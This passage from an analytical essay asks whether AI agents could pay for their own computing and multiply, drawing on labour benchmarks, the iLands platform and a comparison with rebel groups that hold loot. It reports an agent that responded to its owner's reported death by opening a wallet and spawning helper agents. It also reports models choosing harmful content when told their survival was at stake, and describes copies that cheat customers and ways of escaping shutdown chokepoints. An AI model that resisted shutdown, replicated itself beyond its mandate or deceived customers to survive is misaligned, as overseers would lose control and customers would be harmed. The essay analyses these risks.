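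The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of paid work, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges pass an agent's work if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, puts the top score in July 2026 at 16.1%.

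It isn't clear whether an agent with these scores would make a profit. Scale AI reports that the median project paid $200 and took a professional about 11.5 hours. An agent that succeeded on 15.8% of such projects would earn about $32 per attempt, but the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. The average project is worth about $580, which would raise expected earnings to about $92 per attempt if expensive projects were no harder to complete. The Center for AI Safety gives only the spending limit, and the actual cost per project may have been well below it.

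An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it is good at, but it would need to know which those are. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system judge the projects, it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while human judges passed 8.3%. An agent that overrated its own work in this way would waste money on projects that clients then rejected.

The testers also supplied the instructions, files and software, so the agents never had to find a client or negotiate a price. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tasks are so self-contained that high scores don't mean an agent could do a whole job.

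### Agents that pay for their own computing

iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, makes agents pay for the computing power they use. Users create an agent and give it a personality, and the agent can then offer its services to people online. Its balance is in "tokens", and it goes dormant when they run out. The platform counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October.

Most of these agents do not support themselves. Users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report in *Nature*. In a September statement reposted by Smith (2026), the founder wrote that 1,000 tokens cost about $1, that the average agent used about 230 a day, and that the company was covering much of the cost. He also wrote that only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant, but many had probably not had time to run out of tokens. New agents start with 3,000–10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to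 43 days at the average rate, and the platform had been open for only about six weeks.

Some agents have found paying customers. One called Pip emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin in September asking for small paid jobs. After Shevlin posted the email online, two readers paid Pip $20 for a job and $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. These customers seem to have paid for the novelty, which would wear off if thousands of agents sent the same email. Another philosopher, Jeff Sebo, received more than 50 messages from iLands agents in a week, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). One agent reported no orders in 26 days, according to *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026).

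Other trials have brought in very little. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that in November 2026 a developer told several AI models that their owner had died. The developer claimed that one of them opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 helper agents and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the model was running on software the developer had written to let it schedule its own work. Even if the claim is true, the model earned money at a rate of about $4 a day, while Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, as a very low cost for running a single agent.

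Running Unattended, a business operated by an AI, started with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A human opened its accounts. It had no revenue on its second day, which is too early to mean much, but according to its log, a similar AI-run business still reported none after about 200 days.

Agents seem better able to spend money than to earn it. In February 2026, a developer reported that his agent had paid for a second agent's server and model access from a Bitcoin wallet, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*. The same month, another developer announced Automaton, an agent that is meant to fund copies of itself from its profits and stops when its wallet is empty. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes the design but reports no earnings. Claims about cryptocurrency agents need particular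 caution. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that researchers surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most of the platforms.

### Point by point

The table compares rebels who hold a lootable resource with AI agents that fund copies of themselves. Most of the entries about the agents are inferences, because nobody has observed a large population of them.

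| | Rebels | Agents | Basis for the claim about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of profit | Rent from a site they hold by force | Pay for work that others can also offer | Inference |
| Chokepoints | Roads, export offices, smelters, banks | Payment firms, cloud companies, model providers | Qu and colleagues, and inference |
| New members | Recruits whose commitment is hidden | Copies that start out alike | Inference |
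| Command | Weaker when commanders hold the money | Depends on who controls the wallets | Wallet types from Qu and colleagues, effects inferred |
| People they depend on | Workers and taxpayers, whom they can coerce | Customers, who can refuse | iLands, and inference |

The most important difference is probably profit. UNITA could sell a diamond for far more than it cost to dig, partly because it could keep other diggers out by force. An agent that writes code or designs logos can't stop other people from running a similar model openly, with a bank account and a good reputation, and offering the same work. In the invented example, these competitors would make a profit at any price above $48 a day, while the uncontrolled copies need $52 to replace those that are shut down. Competition could therefore push the price to a level where honest operators survive and the uncontrolled copies die out.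 Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to push down freelancers' pay, but that would also reduce what the agents can earn.

This argument is weaker when agents have only just learned a kind of work, because prices still reflect what humans charge. The median Remote Labor Index project pays roughly $17 an hour, so an agent that could do it reliably for a few dollars would have a large margin until competitors arrived. The argument also doesn't apply to crime, where honest operators don't compete. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may find illegal activities pay better than legal ones. Stolen money or computing power would be much closer to loot than wages are.

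Chokepoints should matter more to agents than to rebels. Rebels who lose their mine can still take food from a village, but a copy of an agent stops running when it loses its server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that whoever runs the servers or the model can shut an agent down even if it owns a wallet. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that agents can't sign contracts or prove who they are without a human sponsor.

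Qu and colleagues reply that agents can spread across several companies and countries, so central control affects how common agents are but not whether they exist. They also note that whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can control it without a verified identity. How much this helps an agent probably depends on its model. If anyone can download the model, the agent needs only rented hardware. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off every copy it identifies.

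Copying an AI agent avoids the adverse selection that rebel leaders face, because the copies start with the same abilities and tendencies. But a bad tendency could therefore appear in all of them at once. *MemeEconomy* (2026) found that every AI model it tested chose harmful content substantially more often when told that its economic survival was at stake. The more advanced models also became less likely to acknowledge the harm in their reasoning. The test was a simulation, so it may not predict how agents would treat real customers.

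Copies that can change their own methods won't stay identical. Suppose half deal honestly and earn $60 a day, while the other half cheat customers and earn $66. At the invented costs, the number of honest copies grows by 6% a day and the number of cheats by 9%, so after 60 days about 84% of the copies would be cheats, even though no copy had changed its behaviour in that time. A rebel group can change in a similar way as opportunists replace members who leave. The cheats would lose their advantage if customer complaints raised their daily shutdown rate by three percentage points.

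Control of the copies would depend on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: all the copies share one wallet with the developer, each copy has its own wallet, or each has its own wallet but pays part of its surplus to the developer as a tax. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear earlier, because developers profit from both. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies by withdrawing the money, much as Charles Taylor could stop paying a disobedient commander. Copies with their own wallets would be harder to control, as commanders with their own diamond fields are. But fragmentation would probably hinder agents from multiplying less than it hinders rebels from winning a war, because each copy can earn money and reproduce without orders.

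Rebels can force miners to dig and farmers to pay, but agents doing legal work need people to choose them over other suppliers. Most of the researchers who received iLands emails seem to have ignored them. Agents could sell to each other, but the money for electricity and servers still has to come from outside the group.

### Could earnings still remove the main limit?

If agents could reliably earn more than they cost, a sponsor's willingness to pay would no longer limit their numbers. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, and running costs are falling. Agents on iLands also economise, often choosing cheaper AI models to make their tokens last longer, according to Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026).

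Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could pay for itself even if it made money in only one narrow field, or only some of the time, saving for the periods in between. They add that even a few agents that are hard to shut down could do serious damage, as early malware did. These are good reasons not to dismiss the scenario, but they mostly concern whether some agents could survive. To grow to large numbers, agents would need a profit margin that lasts as more copies enter the market.

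Better AI models won't necessarily widen that margin, because honest operators can use them too. As tasks get longer, their costs may also rise faster than the pay. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that mistakes accumulate over a long task, so the expected computing cost of finishing it rises steeply with its length. The argument relies on a small sample, and its author treats the estimates as uncertain.

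Qu and colleagues also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they cost. A useful trial would charge agents the full price of their computing power and stop their owners from adding money. Agents would not be allowed to ask for help to "survive", so that customers paid only for the work, and ordinary businesses could compete with them using the same models. If the agents still made a profit after several months, their earnings would look more like rent, and the comparison with loot would be much stronger.
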